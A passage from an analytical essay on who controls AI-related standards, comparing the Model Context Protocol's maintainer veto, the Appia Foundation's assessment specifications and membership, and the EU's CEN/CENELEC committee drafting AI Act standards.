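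Under its rules, the Model Context Protocol project has three main levels of authority. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and can overrule Maintainers by majority vote. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers, and can veto any decision by either group. Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasons publicly, and the rules describe their role as similar to that of the "Benevolent Dictator for Life" who leads some open-source projects.

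Both Lead Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer Update* (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April, and both men signed the project's plans as Lead Maintainers in August, in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). The maintainers below them work for a wider range of companies. Clare Liguori of AWS became a Core Maintainer in April, and Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) also lists Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI as maintainers. Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Cooper as a member of the fund's board.

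The succession rules would let this arrangement continue. Under Model Context Protocol's *Governance Succession and Amendment*, when a Lead Maintainer leaves, the remaining Lead Maintainers choose the replacement. If Delimarsky left, Soria Parra could appoint another Anthropic employee without a vote by anyone at AWS, Microsoft or OpenAI. The protocol's *Contributor Ladder* says the Core Maintainers have the final decision on technical direction, which is hard to reconcile with the veto. In a serious dispute, the power to remove Core Maintainers would probably matter more than that description.

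The transfer therefore dispersed ownership and control of the money, but left final authority over the specification with two Lead Maintainers, both employees of the company that created it. By October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations. Adding members increases the fund's budget and broadens its board, but does not weaken the Lead Maintainers' veto. If MCP applied the Kubernetes limit on seats per employer to its leadership, at least one Lead Maintainer would have to come from another company.

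This still falls short of capture. Anthropic's competitors employ people who know MCP well, and they could afford to maintain a fork. A company that forked MCP alone would lose compatibility with existing tools, but AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI together might bring enough users to avoid that. Anthropic also needs these companies to keep supporting MCP, because the protocol would be of little use without them.

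MCP's maintainers also have some power over conformance. They rank the software kits that developers use to build MCP programs, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that the official Ruby kit reached the top tier with a perfect score on the conformance tests. A biased ranking would cause limited harm because developers can see whether two programs connect, whereas customers can't check a safety certificate as easily.

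### Appia's two layers of specifications

The Appia Foundation plans to write criteria that such certificates could be based on. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June as a neutral body, so unlike the Alliance and MCP, it never had a single corporate owner. It belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts groups writing specifications.

International standards bodies have already published general requirements for AI, and companies increasingly have to prove to customers that they meet them. Appia's specifications turn these requirements into criteria that an assessor can check. The Requirements and Guidance layer covers what a system has to do, and the Assessment Enablement layer covers how to evaluate it. If a general standard required a model to be robust, the first layer might name the kinds of attack the model should withstand, and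 the second might specify the tests and the evidence an assessor should see. Specification writers can favour a vendor mainly through their choice of these details.

The specifications come in modules, so each company assesses only the parts it controls, and it remains responsible for those parts. Its customers can then rely on the results, an arrangement Appia calls "evidence pass-through". For example, an AI company might show that its model meets the modules on resistance to attack. A software company that builds a loan-assessment program on the model would accept that evidence and assess only what it had added. A bank that bought the program would assess how its staff used it.

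This would save a lot of repeated work, but one weak assessment could affect everyone further along the chain. Suppose ten companies build on a model with a hidden defect. If each tested the model separately and had a 30% chance of finding the defect, the chance that at least one would find it is

*1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97.2%*

If ten companies each paid $50,000 to test for the same defect, they would spend $500,000 in total. A single, more thorough assessment for $100,000 might have an 80% chance of finding the defect, but if it didn't, all ten companies would pass the defect on. This calculation overstates the benefit of separate testing, because companies that used similar methods would tend to miss the same things. Even so, relying on one assessment makes the quality of the shared criteria, and who writes them, much more important.

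### Who writes Appia's criteria

The Appia Foundation classifies its 13 initial members by their role in the AI industry. Members write the specifications in working groups that any member may join.

| Part in the AI business | Initial members |
|---|---|
| Using AI in their own products and services | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Supplying models, platforms or computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
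| Testing, assessing or certifying | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insurance | Armilla AI |

Appia has steering, general and contributor members. General members help set the direction of all the work, while contributors take part in particular projects. The Steering Committee decides whether Appia will run its own certification schemes or leave them to others. Appia's public description omits the voting rules and the fee for each membership tier. A university or consumer group would need to know both to judge how much influence it might have.

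Appia promises that anyone can read and use its specifications free of charge, but this does not necessarily allow critics to publish a stricter version. Each Joint Development Foundation project has its own membership agreement and charters, and its working groups choose their copyright and patent terms through those charters. Appia has not named its terms in its public FAQ. The patent terms will matter if a specification requires a member's patented testing method. Some of Appia's specifications also refer to ISO/IEC standards, which a company may have to buy to follow the specifications in full.

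Free publication lets outsiders find a weak criterion, but they still depend on someone else to change it. Suppose Appia's members decided that a model passes if it resists 90% of a set of attacks, and researchers showed that a safe product needs 99%. The researchers could publish their evidence, and even their own specification. But if banks and insurers asked suppliers only for the evidence Appia requires, a supplier that met the 99% threshold would pay for extra work without gaining a customer.

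Members also have the advantage of working on the criteria before outsiders see the final text. Nemko Digital, part of the testing company that is one of the founders, describes early participation as a chance to shape the criteria "while they are still taking form". Nemko hopes to sell assessments, and membership lets it prepare its services while other assessors wait. This is a normal benefit of joining a standards body, but it is also a good reason to publish drafts early and answer outsiders' comments before the members approve anything.

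Appia plans to give academics, governments and civil society groups an advisory board. The board would bring objections to the members' attention, but advisory boards normally cannot block a decision. In the tank-lining case, the company under threat got a hearing and still lost. Appia could give its advisers more influence by requiring a published answer to each formal objection, or by letting them send a disputed criterion back to the working group.

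### The members' case for taking part

The members have a reasonable case for writing the criteria themselves, because they know how the systems work and will have to supply the evidence. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Ann O'Leary, argued that open specifications could turn leading developers' practices into a common foundation and give governments and the public more confidence. Nemko's Pepijn van der Laan said that many organisations struggle with the number of frameworks and interpretations. A company selling in ten countries could save a lot if one set of evidence satisfied customers in all of them.

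*Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues that any large vendor acting alone would probably have written a framework to suit itself. Google is unlikely to accept a test that favours OpenAI, and Microsoft sells products that compete with both. Their rivalry should make it hard for any one of them to capture Appia.

The six members that mainly use AI provide a further check. Mastercard and Siemens buy or build on models from companies like OpenAI and face the consequences if a model fails, so they should want suppliers to provide strong evidence. Armilla, an insurer, also has reason to want sound criteria, because it loses money if they make a dangerous system look safe. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said that credible shared criteria would make AI systems more insurable.

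These checks are weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, mentions people whose loans, schooling or jobs depend on AI. If a loan program unfairly rejects an applicant, the bank may never learn of the mistake, and an insurer that pays only for successful claims may not count the loss either. Representatives of borrowers, pupils and workers would therefore add a check that competition among the 13 companies does not provide.

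### The European committee

The European Union has an older system that tries to give such people a voice. JTC 21, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI Act's standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Conformity Assessment under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that these harmonised standards will carry the usual presumption of compliance. Appia's specifications have no such legal effect, and Appia tells companies that meeting its criteria is a technical result that does not prove they have obeyed the law.

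Industry is well represented on JTC 21 too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. That figure does not reflect how often each member attended or whether the consultants sided with the companies. The European committee still has a much broader membership than Appia, a newer body whose initial members are all companies.

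Sending more experts to a drafting group does not give a company such as Microsoft a formal vote. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which vote on whether to adopt a European standard. A 2022 change to EU law reserved the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission for these bodies' representatives. Companies that follow a standard get the presumption of compliance only after the Commission accepts the standard.

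However, national delegates usually vote on a text that experts have already written, and a large company can pay several people to work on the draft for years. The headcount is therefore more informative about drafting than about adoption. Robbins also had the most influence over the fire code during drafting, even though public officials held the final vote.

EU law requires the standards bodies to enable small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups to participate, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent them. These organisations can comment and take part in drafting, but do not vote on adoption. Public funding helps groups that could not otherwise send anyone, but a consumer organisation with one AI specialist still has less capacity than a company with a whole department.

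The European Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The measures let a small drafting group finish the most delayed texts, and let CEN and CENELEC publish a standard straight after a successful public consultation and vote, without the usual second vote. These steps save months, but they leave fewer people able to correct a draft and fewer chances to do so.

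### How the four arrangements compare

| | Open Secure AI Alliance | Appia Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Separate for each project, such as Apache for NOOA | Free to read and use; working groups set the legal terms | Open source | Copyright held by the standards bodies |
| How to join | Through the Linux Foundation | As a steering, general or contributor member | As a member of the fund, for example at Gold, Silver or Associate level; coders can also contribute directly | Through a national standards body |
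| Who decides | Voting rules not set out on its home page | Members draft; a Steering Committee decides on certification schemes | Core Maintainers vote; Lead Maintainers can veto | National standards bodies |
| Control of tests | Contributors run their own tools; SAFE may publish shared tests | Members write the criteria | The project ranks software kits by their test results | The committee writes the standards; the AI Act determines who assesses products |
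| Public-interest groups | Researchers and government bodies proposed as SAFE members | Advisory board planned | The Gates Foundation is a Gold Member | EU-supported groups take part without a vote |

Joining costs more than a membership fee. Some Linux Foundation funds also require members to join the Linux Foundation itself. *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, for example, requires this for a fund that supports another open-source project. Staff time may cost even more. If one engineer spends half of each week following the drafts and meetings, the salary for that time could easily exceed the fee a small organisation pays. Waiving fees would help charities join, but a grant for staff time would do more to get their proposals into the text.

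MCP has the most open licence, but it gives outsiders less say than CEN and CENELEC do. Anyone may copy MCP, but two Anthropic employees can veto changes to the official version. CEN and CENELEC keep the copyright in their standards, but no company can veto one, and consumer groups have a recognised place in the process. Appia could combine open licensing with outside influence by choosing a licence that allows modified versions and giving some votes to people who do not sell or use the systems it assesses.

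Appia expects that some of its specifications could become foundational standards if the established bodies adopt them. A committee that is behind schedule would have good reason to start from a finished text, especially one that companies already used, and the resulting standard might follow that text as closely as the shared container format followed Docker's. Microsoft and Google, having helped write the draft at Appia, could then also send experts to the committee that reviewed it. The committee can guard against this by asking who wrote each part of a donated text and having people from outside Appia test the criteria before it adopts them.
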